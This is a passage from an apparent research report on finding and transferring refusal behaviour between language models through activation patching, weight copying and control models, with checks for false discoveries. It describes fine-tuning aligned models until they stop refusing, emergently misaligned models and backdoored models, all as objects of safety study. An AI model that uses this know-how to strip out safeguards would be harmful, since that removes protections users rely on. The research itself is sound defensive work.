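To interpret an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, and checked which words became most probable. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training subject, depending on the kind of model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary". Adding the difference to a tuned model's activations also made it write text like its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

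Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for 39% with fifty questions.

A difference vector between a misaligned model and its clean ancestor therefore probably reflects the subject of the training data as well as the misalignment. The subject can outweigh even much broader training. Traces of false facts were still readable when the researchers used the base model in the comparison instead of the original chat model, although the difference then also included everything the model had learned from chat training. This could be a problem for repairs, because a company's customised model may differ from its aligned ancestor mainly in the subject of the company's data.

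The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document has the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. The researchers tested this by removing the tuned model's change along the average difference. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in Qwen and Llama but became slightly worse in Gemma, where removing changes along comparison directions had a similar effect.

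Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the traces. Adding 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 training documents made the traces much weaker, and in Llama they fell to the level of the untuned model. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for identifying the training aim. But the added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially Llama's. Using fewer training documents had the same drawback, so a donor with weaker traces may also show less of the target behaviour.

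Broad chat tuning left few or no traces, so the problem mainly affects experiments on narrowly tuned models. These include the models with emergent misalignment or hidden behaviours that researchers often use to test comparison methods. Chat tuning also makes several changes at once, but they are more varied and harder to identify.

Gentler training can also change a localisation result. Nief and colleagues repeated their experiments on film casts with a lower learning rate, no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 10,000 extra examples from web pages and film reviews. The important positions were still the actor's name and the last token, but using the donor's weights at only one of them restored less of the performance than before.

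### Effects that exist only in the hybrid

Every error so far has come from a real difference between the two models, but some effects appear only when parts of the two are combined. Laubrock tested whether models could tell human-written summaries from AI-written ones, using a sensitivity score, *d′*. A score of 0 means the model can't tell them apart, and a negative score means it tends to mistake each kind for the other. The hybrids below combine the lower layers of the SFT version of Apertus 1.5 8B with the upper layers of its base model.

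| Layers from the SFT model | *d′* | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 0 |
| First layer | 0.73 | −0.64 |
| First 8 of 32 layers | −0.50 | 1.98 |
| All (SFT model) | −0.04 | 1 |

The base model's upper layers may be responding to unfamiliar input in a way that neither complete model does. This explains the fractions more simply than supposing that the first eight layers contain twice the effect of training and that the first layer works against it. Copying activations produced similar results. At layer 12, copying the SFT model's activations at the tokens after the summary lowered the base model's score to −0.48, far below the SFT model's own score.

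A fluency check would not have caught this, because all the hybrids predicted ordinary text well. The eight-layer hybrid did show one warning sign, a combined probability of only 0.39 for the two permitted answers, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the SFT model.

To check whether combining layers always has such effects, Laubrock tested the same kind of hybrids on judging factual statements, which training had hardly affected. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two complete models, compared with 6 of 18 on the summaries. For OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 1 of 14 and 4 of 18. However, the models were good at judging facts and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily change the ranking. Laubrock points out that the right control would be an equally hard task on which training had not changed the models' performance.

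In the same study, one version of the prompt put the question before the summary. Laubrock replaced the activations before, within and after the summary separately, and the effects did not add up to the effect of replacing them all. In Apertus, putting the SFT model's activations at the question into the base model raised the base model's score from 0.36 to 0.55, although the SFT model itself scored −0.19. If effects do not add up within one pair of models, subtracting the effects of a control sibling may also give the wrong result.

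### When alignment reorganises the network

A location correctly identified in the donor can still be the wrong place to edit the recipient. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested how far the weights behind harmful answers are separate from those behind ordinary abilities. In aligned models, disabling a small set of weights greatly reduced harmful answers with limited damage to other abilities. In models without alignment training, the two sets of weights were much harder to separate. Across the published training stages of OLMo 3 7B, the separation developed gradually and was clearest after preference training.

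Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training reorganises the network. If they are right, a compact set of weights in the aligned model may not correspond to any compact set in the original model. The weights at the same positions in the original may also support ordinary abilities, so editing them could do damage that tests on the aligned model would not reveal. This is an inference, because the researchers did not apply locations found in one model to another, and they studied how models produce harmful answers rather than how they refuse.

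It is also uncertain whether alignment training causes the separation. Aligned models have had more training of every kind, which could be the cause instead, and the researchers say only a controlled experiment could distinguish the two explanations. They found no separation in a Mistral model that had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, which suggests further training alone is not enough. But that model is a weak control because it comes from a different family.

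Reorganisation may affect some parts of the computation more than others. Laubrock trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text from the activations of one model in a pair of base and post-trained models, then applied them to the other. At the tokens of the text itself, the classifiers worked almost as well on the other model, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in *d′* at any depth. At the last token before the answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9. Many of the classifiers for the text tokens were already perfect, which could hide small changes, but on short chat messages, where they were not perfect, the largest loss was still only 0.16. A component that represents the content of a prompt may therefore carry over better than one that helps to form the answer.

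Tuning does not always reorganise a mechanism. Prakash and colleagues found attention heads that had the same roles before and after arithmetic training, but such training changes a model far less than the full process of turning a base model into an aligned assistant.

### Control siblings in practice

A well-chosen control sibling has many of the same bundled changes as the donor. Nief and colleagues built an unusually close match using the reversal curse, a weakness of language models. A model that learns "Tom Cruise stars in a movie with Josh Hartnett" usually can't name Cruise when asked who starred with Hartnett. The donor's training data included each pair of actors in both orders, while the control sibling's included only one. The control sibling therefore learned the names, films and sentence forms, but could not answer questions in the other order.

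The donor's attention output weights and MLPs were enough to restore most of the performance in this sibling, and the other attention weights added little. Restoring performance in the original untuned model also required tuned attention weights, both at the first actor's name and at the last token. These could come from the control sibling, which had never learned the tested facts in the required order.

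The attention weights therefore seem to hold an ability to handle this kind of sentence, learned along with the fact, while the late output weights and MLPs retrieve the fact itself. If the researchers had compared the donor only with the untuned model, they could have attributed both changes to the fact.

This experiment uses the control sibling as the recipient instead of subtracting its scores. Both models then already have the bundled changes, so there is no need to assume that the effects of those changes add to those of the target change. The match is still imperfect because the donor presumably saw more text as well as the extra order. The results also apply only to Gemma and Llama.

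Refusal has no obvious equivalent of the reversal curse, but Laubrock's training experiment suggests another design. Laubrock trained five kinds of model from the OLMo 2 7B base, with three random seeds each. The five kinds shared the same 20,000 training conversations and differed only in about 2,000 added examples.

| Added examples | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a news text, with correct labels | Donor |
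| The same task with random labels | Controls for the question and answer format |
| The same task with labels based on how formal the text is | Tests whether a false rule is learned |
| The same texts with a question about their subject | Controls for practice at judging texts |
| None | Controls for the conversations |

Correct labels improved the models' judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed their judgements of chat messages. Some signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chats, and the models apparently applied what they had learned from news to both. A researcher who tested only on chats would have concluded that correct labels make the models' judgements worse.

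Laubrock used these models to study how training affects judgements, not to choose components to edit. A similar control model for refusal could train on the same requests and refusals as the donor, but with the refusals assigned at random to harmful and harmless requests. It would learn the wording and tone of refusals but not their connection to harm. This design is untested, and a control that refuses at random would still have learned part of the target behaviour.

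Training a control sibling requires the donor's starting point and something close to its training data, which are often not public. Published checkpoints can partly replace a control sibling. In OLMo 2, for example, *d′* on the summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and was still −0.44 at the end of post-training. Comparing the base model with the SFT version would capture this change without adding the effects of two later stages.

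Another option is to use several donors that share the target behaviour but differ in the other changes bundled with it. Orgad and colleagues identified weights linked to emergent misalignment using one kind of harmful advice, such as medical or financial, and disabled them before training the model on another kind. In most cases, this reduced the resulting misalignment. The located weights must therefore contribute more than the subject of the advice.

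### Listing what else changed

To design a control sibling, researchers need to know which bundled changes to expect, and one way to find out is to compare the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into general hypotheses, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". Another language model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the behaviour appeared, and how often it appeared in the predicted model.

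One pair consisted of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version trained on risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice, and its prediction was right every time the behaviour appeared, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts. The method also found that the tuned model made more factual errors and wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. Comparing these models' activations on general prompts could easily turn up components related to length instead of misalignment. A suitable control sibling would have learned to give short, sound financial advice.

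A second method compared the features that a sparse autoencoder detected in the answers. It missed the change in length but was better at finding specific words and symbols.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found real side effects, including shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, but missed the assumption itself. Few of the prompts could have revealed it, and even on those it rarely appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's activations might have found it. Comparing answers is a good way to discover bundled changes, but finding only a few doesn't prove that there are no others.

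Asking the tuned model what changed is not yet a reliable alternative. Yoshida and colleagues trained add-on modules that make a tuned model report whether it has become safer or riskier. On new models and new categories of harm, their best design was right 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, compared with 48% and 51% for always guessing the most common label.

### Conditions for isolating a behaviour

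These results suggest five conditions under which a comparison should isolate the target change. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Problem it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Donor and control sibling learn from matched data | Bundled changes | Tested by Nief and colleagues for facts about films; inference for refusal |
| The two models differ by one stage or kind of training | Bundled changes from other stages | Laubrock traced a change to one stage; better localisation is an inference |
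| The models share an ancestor | Mismatched components | Assumed in these experiments; supported by the lack of matching neurons in unrelated models |
| The prompts bring out the target behaviour | Changes that appear on all kinds of text | Tested by Chen and colleagues, who found the most effective neurons with safety prompts |
| Several training runs give the same result | Drift | Tested by Chen and colleagues for (IA)³; inference for full fine-tuning |

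No experiment described here meets all five conditions for refusal, so the claim that together they would be enough is an inference. The conditions also don't prevent effects that exist only in the hybrid, or errors from the comparison method, such as the crosscoder artefacts that make shared concepts look new.

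## How can one verify that the right thing was found and transferred?

Suppose a researcher copies 200 neurons from a donor into a recipient, and the recipient starts to refuse harmful requests. The result could support three different claims:

1. The edit works. The recipient now refuses harmful requests, including new ones, and has lost nothing important.
2. The location is special. The same kind of edit to other neurons would have done much less.
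3. The recipient now uses the donor's mechanism. It arrives at a refusal through the same internal steps.

Researchers often treat evidence that an edit changed the model's behaviour as evidence that it was made in the right location and that both models produce the behaviour in the same way. Testing the edited model's answers is enough to show the change in behaviour. Showing that the location was right requires comparing it with other locations. Showing that both models produce the behaviour in the same way requires interventions inside both, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

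Which claim needs verifying depends on the purpose. A company that just wants a safer model needs only the first. Anyone who plans to monitor refusal by watching those 200 neurons needs the second, and anyone who expects the recipient to behave like the donor in untested situations needs the third.

### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to edit that fact. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that brought back the right answer when restored seemed to hold the fact.

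Hase and colleagues changed facts mainly with ROME, which edits the MLP output weights in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's developers chose an early layer because causal tracing pointed to early layers on average. Hase and colleagues instead checked individual facts, taking 652 that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J gets right. They edited each fact at nine different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

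| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, tracing adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits even tended to be slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13).

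ROME worked almost perfectly on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success to predict. But an edit that works at nearly every layer can't confirm where a fact is stored. The result also held for other measures of success, such as whether the new answer carried over to paraphrased prompts.

Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer to the same noisy prompt that tracing uses, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

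These experiments used single models and simple facts, but cross-model patching relies on the same reasoning as causal tracing. A high recovery fraction at a layer is therefore not enough to show that the layer's weights are the best ones to edit.

### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a special location. They repeated a known method for making a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The model was Alpaca-7B, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The first experiment had four steps:

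1. For each head, train a simple classifier (a probe) to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output at the last token. Choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. Add a vector to each chosen head's output, based on the average difference between true and false answers.
3. Score the model's written answers for truthfulness and for informativeness, and multiply the two scores.
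4. Repeat the edit with 16 random sets of 16 heads.

The chosen heads did far better than the random ones (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. But this comparison may overstate how special the chosen heads are, because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its average difference may be mostly noise, so the edit to that head will be weak even if a better one would work.

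Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They used preference training, which makes true answers more probable relative to false ones, but allowed it to change the residual stream *h* only in this way:

*h* (edited) = *h* + (*a* · *o*) Σ *Wₖ bₖ*, summed over the selected heads *k* in a layer

Here *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and *Wₖ* is the output matrix of head *k*. Both *a* and *bₖ* are learned. The sum is a fixed vector that the selected heads could write, and *a* · *o* determines how strongly it is added at each token.

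With this optimised edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as preference training across all the heads, but the same random sets that had failed before were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of them matched training across all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, so none of them can be the only place where truthfulness is stored.

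The single-head edits are less local than they sound, because the restriction applies to *bₖ* but not to *a*. Each edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The choice of head still mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match full training, but the probes did not show which heads would match it.

The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though they are not special for controlling what it writes. The study covers only one model and one behaviour, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself prove that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

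### How far the objection reaches

An optimised edit can have thousands of adjustable numbers. In Alpaca-7B, even the single-head version has about 4,200. Copying a donor's values leaves nothing to adjust once the researcher has chosen the components, so it is much less likely than an optimised edit to succeed at an arbitrary location.

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) makes a similar argument about switching neurons off. Switching neurons off can change a model in only a few ways, so success depends on having found the right ones, whereas training can succeed without good localisation. The safety-neuron experiments are consistent with this, since patching random sets of neurons had no effect. Wang and Veitch's result therefore doesn't overturn the evidence from patching.

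The objection becomes stronger the more freely the edit can change the model, and it applies in full once researchers retrain the weights at the chosen location. The control must therefore be able to change the model just as freely.

| Edit | What can be adjusted | Fair control |
|---|---|---|
| Copy donor values into a ranked list of components | Length of the list | Copy donor values into random components |
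| Search for the set that works best | Membership of the set | Repeat the search with that set excluded |
| Fit a mask or steering vector | Up to millions of numbers | Fit one elsewhere with the same data |
| Retrain weights at the chosen location | Every weight there | Retrain as many weights at random locations |

The second row applies to the repair that used 17 attention heads. Pasting 17 random units is a weak control for a set found by search. A stronger test would be to exclude those 17 heads, rerun the whole search, and check whether it finds another set that works as well.

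### A procedure for checking a transfer

Seven checks cover the main alternative explanations:

1. Repeat the edit at random components in the same layers, with changes of similar size. This rules out the possibility that any edit of that size and depth would work.
2. Repeat it with values from a control sibling. This rules out a bundled change, such as shorter answers, as the cause of the better score.
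3. Give these components the recipient's values in the donor. If the donor stops refusing, its refusals depend on them. The complement test, which copies everything except these components into the recipient, rules out an equally good route elsewhere.
4. Use prompts from new sources and judge complete written answers. This rules out an edit that only fits the selection prompts, or one that only improves multiple-choice scores, which disagreed with written answers in the medical-advice experiment.
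5. Test harmless requests and unrelated abilities. This rules out an edit that makes the model refuse everything or damages it.
6. Repeat the work with several random seeds, both for training the donor and for drawing the controls. This rules out luck.
7. Tune the edited recipient further and test it again. This rules out an effect that ordinary use would soon remove.

Checks 1 to 3 mainly test whether the location is special, while checks 4, 5 and 7 mainly test whether the edit works. Even an edit that passes all seven may not use the donor's mechanism.

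### Choosing fair random components

Matching by layer matters because some layers contain most of the top-ranked neurons for almost any task. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ranks neurons by how well they distinguish contrasting prompts. In a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the last three layers contained 87% of the top 200 neurons for refusal, 86.5% of those for naming capital cities and 82.5% of those for subject-verb agreement. The base models showed a similar pattern. Comparing late refusal neurons with random neurons from the whole network would therefore partly compare late layers with early ones.

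Random neurons are harder to match by size of change, because if researchers select the neurons with the highest change scores, no others score as high. Researchers can instead enlarge the patch at the random neurons until it moves the residual stream as far as the real patch does.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned aligned models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing, then removed the two largest singular directions from the weight update. The models then refused 76% to 100% of harmful requests, whereas removing two random directions never raised the refusal rate above 26%. But the two largest directions contain more of the update than two random ones, so removing them also undoes more of the training. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show that the two directions are specific to refusal.

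The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. A simple *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

With ten random sets, *p* cannot fall below 1/11, about 0.09, even if the chosen set beats them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) averages over 30 random draws and finds that even very small random subsets of neurons carry information about whether a sentence is grammatical. A random set can therefore do well, and a single draw would give a poor estimate of how often this happens.

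### False discoveries and backup neurons

Testing many neurons separately produces false positives. If a researcher tests 500 neurons that have no special role and accepts every *p*-value below 0.05, about 25 will pass by chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, dealt with this problem in ten models that process both images and text. Their method compares prompts within one model, without a donor:

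1. Find neurons whose activations differ most between harmful prompts that the model refuses and safe prompts that it answers. This reduces roughly a million neurons to about 2,000.
2. Take up to 500 of the best candidates. Replace each one's activation with its average on safe prompts, and measure how far the probability of starting with a refusal falls.
3. Do the same with 300 control neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates.
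4. Compute how many standard deviations each candidate's effect lies above the average control effect, and convert this to a *p*-value.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and accept the first *k* neurons.

The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted neurons below 5%. With 500 candidates, the 50th smallest *p*-value has to be 0.005 or lower for the first 50 to pass.

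These controls match the candidates by layer but not by size of change. The researchers chose the candidates because their activations on harmful and safe prompts differ strongly, so setting them to their safe average probably moves them further than it moves the controls. Some candidates may have passed for that reason alone. The same problem would arise in a comparison of two models, where the donor's activation would replace the safe average.

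Li and colleagues searched three times to catch neurons that compensate for removed ones, with previously confirmed neurons held at their safe averages. The first round found only 38% to 78% of each model's final list. In Gemma-4-31B, the three rounds confirmed 64, 29 and 30 neurons, so a fourth would probably have found more. If a donor keeps refusing after the third check in the procedure, the components may still matter, so the researcher should search for backups before rejecting them.

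A comparison method can also produce false discoveries. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes a null test that applies the method to two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it reported no spurious differences. This is a useful minimum, but real pairs always differ in something. A harder null test would compare two models trained the same way from different seeds, where any supposed refusal component would be a false discovery.

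### New prompts and written answers

Held-out prompts from the same source can be too easy a test. Li and colleagues found a neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that responds to harmful images. Disabling it reduced refusals by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the same collections, but had no effect on a benchmark built from other images. By contrast, disabling their neurons for harmful text reduced refusals in all ten models, by 9 to 33 points on held-out prompts and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from a new source.

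The scoring method can change the conclusion too. In Gemma-4-31B, disabling the text neurons reduced the rate of stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points on the new prompts. When a language model judged the full answers, the refusal rate fell by only 2 points, so Gemma mostly still declined but in different words. On another set of harmful prompts, the two measures nearly agreed. An edit that adds refusals could fail in the opposite way if the recipient learns to write "I can't help with that" and then helps anyway.

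Tests on harmless requests catch a different failure, in which the model refuses too much. Lee, Lee and colleagues report a repair that raised refusals of harmful requests to 98% but made the model refuse 66% of harmless ones. The neurons that Li and colleagues disabled were more selective. Disabling them changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they checked.

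### Persistence under further tuning

Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested whether a successful localisation shows which layers to protect. They tuned six aligned models on harmful examples and used each model's original version as the donor. At every token, they replaced the tuned model's whole hidden state at one layer with the donor's. Refusals returned abruptly at a depth that was similar across training runs. Patching in the opposite direction on Llama-3.1-8B pointed to the same region.

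They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the harmful tuning. After tuning on a hundred harmful examples, all six models still refused almost nothing. In Llama, the depth at which the donor's activations restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. With the earlier layers frozen, training had removed the refusals by changing later layers. The first localisation was correct for the first training run, but training could also remove refusals without changing the layers it identified.

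Freezing was still useful in milder cases. With only a few harmful examples, it preserved more refusals in all four models tested this way than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere did. Even after a hundred examples, a separate safety classifier rated answers from the models with frozen layers as less harmful.

The edited recipient and the donor should both undergo the kind of tuning the recipient will receive in use. If the donor keeps refusing but the recipient stops, the edit has probably missed something that makes the donor's behaviour robust.

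### Does the recipient use the donor's mechanism?

To support the third claim, researchers have to know some of the donor's internal steps and test them in both models. Prakash and colleagues did this for the attention heads in the box task. If refusal behaviour was transferred, disabling a component that detects harm should stop refusals in both models, and changing one detail of the request should affect the same internal signals in both.

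*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes a measure that could help. It replaces a base model's late layers with those of its tuned descendant and compares the effect in two settings:

dependence = (effect after the tuned model's early layers) − (effect after the base model's early layers)

Suppose the donor's late layers add 50 points of refusal after its own early layers but only 10 after the recipient's. The 40-point difference measures how much the late layers depend on something the recipient's early layers don't supply. If an edit to the recipient's early layers raises the 10 points to 45, it has supplied most of what was missing. This would be good evidence for a shared mechanism, but not proof, because the edit could produce the same signal in a different way. The paper uses this measure to study post-training, and using it to check edits is only this report's suggestion.

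### Planting the difference at a known place

All these checks are indirect, because nobody knows where ordinary training stored a behaviour. The strongest test is to create a model in which the location is known, then check whether a method finds it.

Chang and colleagues built an early test of this kind. They trained four older models to memorise sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they used a fresh copy of the model and let training change the output vectors of only a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons. They then tested how well five methods could find these neurons. The table shows how many of them appeared in three kinds of list when training had changed 0.1% of the neurons and each list could hold up to 0.5%.

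| How the list was chosen | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (Hard Concrete) | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Size of activation | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All five methods did much better than chance. But when the lists were no longer than the planted set, the best method for each model found only 47.5% to 58.9% of the planted neurons. The two methods that learn a mask over all neurons together did best, which supports testing neurons jointly rather than one at a time.

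This test would be trivial for anyone who also had the original model, because only the planted weights changed. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the problem more realistic in *LACUNA*. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own random 5% of most of the model's weights, while ordinary text in the same training could change all of them. Subtracting the original model therefore no longer directly shows which weights store the personal details.

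Boglioni and colleagues used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information. They used a score called AUC to measure whether each method changed the right weights. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest existing method, SimNPO, removed the information nearly as well as a method that was given the location. But SimNPO's AUC was only 0.515, against 0.915 for the method given the location. Testing only the model's answers would have missed almost all of this difference.

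The location also affected how well the removal lasted. After the researchers trained the models on other people's details, fewer of the removed email addresses reappeared with the informed method than with any other, but SimNPO worked equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. Scattered individual weights are also an artificial kind of location, and ordinary training may not store information so neatly.

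Many studies plant a behaviour in a model without controlling where in the model it is stored. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, compares models that contain hidden backdoors with their original versions. Such a test can show whether a method discovers what changed, but not whether it finds the right location, because the true location is unknown.

Neither Chang and colleagues nor Boglioni and colleagues tested patching between a donor and a recipient, but their designs suggest how to test it for refusal. Researchers would train the donor on ordinary conversations, updating all its weights, and on examples of refusals, updating only a chosen set of neurons. They would train a control sibling on the conversations alone. They could then check how many of the chosen neurons each method finds. Activation patching might score badly because it could list unchanged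 neurons like L, and weight grafting should do better.

### An edit that works at an ordinary location

In a hypothetical experiment, a recipient model refuses 20% of harmful requests and its donor refuses 80%. Researchers choose 200 neurons by patching, copy their weights from the donor, and then retrain those neurons on examples of refusals. They repeat the copying and retraining with 19 random sets of neurons, each matched to the original set by layer and size of change.

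| Test (invented results) | No edit | Chosen neurons | Random neurons, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient refuses new harmful requests | 20% | 74% | 73% (68–78%) |
| Recipient refuses harmless requests | 2% | 4% | 4% (2–6%) |
| Recipient's accuracy on general knowledge | 62% | 61% | 61% (60–62%) |
| Recipient refuses harmful requests after further tuning | 19% | 69% | 68% (62–74%) |
| Recipient refuses harmful requests after copying only | 20% | 32% | 24% (21–28%) |
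| Donor refuses harmful requests with the recipient's values in these neurons | 80% | 78% | 79% (77–80%) |

The first four rows show that the edit works. It closes 54 points of the 60-point gap, a recovery fraction of 0.90. It does little damage, and most of its effect survives further tuning.

The same rows show that the location is not special for this edit, since the random sets recover 0.88 of the gap on average. If eight of the 19 random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, *p* is 9/20, or 0.45.

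With copying alone, the chosen neurons beat all 19 random sets, so *p* is 0.05 and the list probably contains some information about where the models differ. But copying accounts for only 12 of the 54 points, and retraining added the other 42. The donor also refuses almost as often without these neurons, so either it doesn't need them or it has backups the researchers haven't found. No row tests whether the recipient uses the donor's mechanism.

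The researchers could reasonably use the edited model, but they should not monitor these 200 neurons for signs that it is about to stop refusing. If copying alone had reached 74% with the chosen neurons and 24% with the random ones, the same behavioural score would also have been good evidence that the researchers had found the right location.
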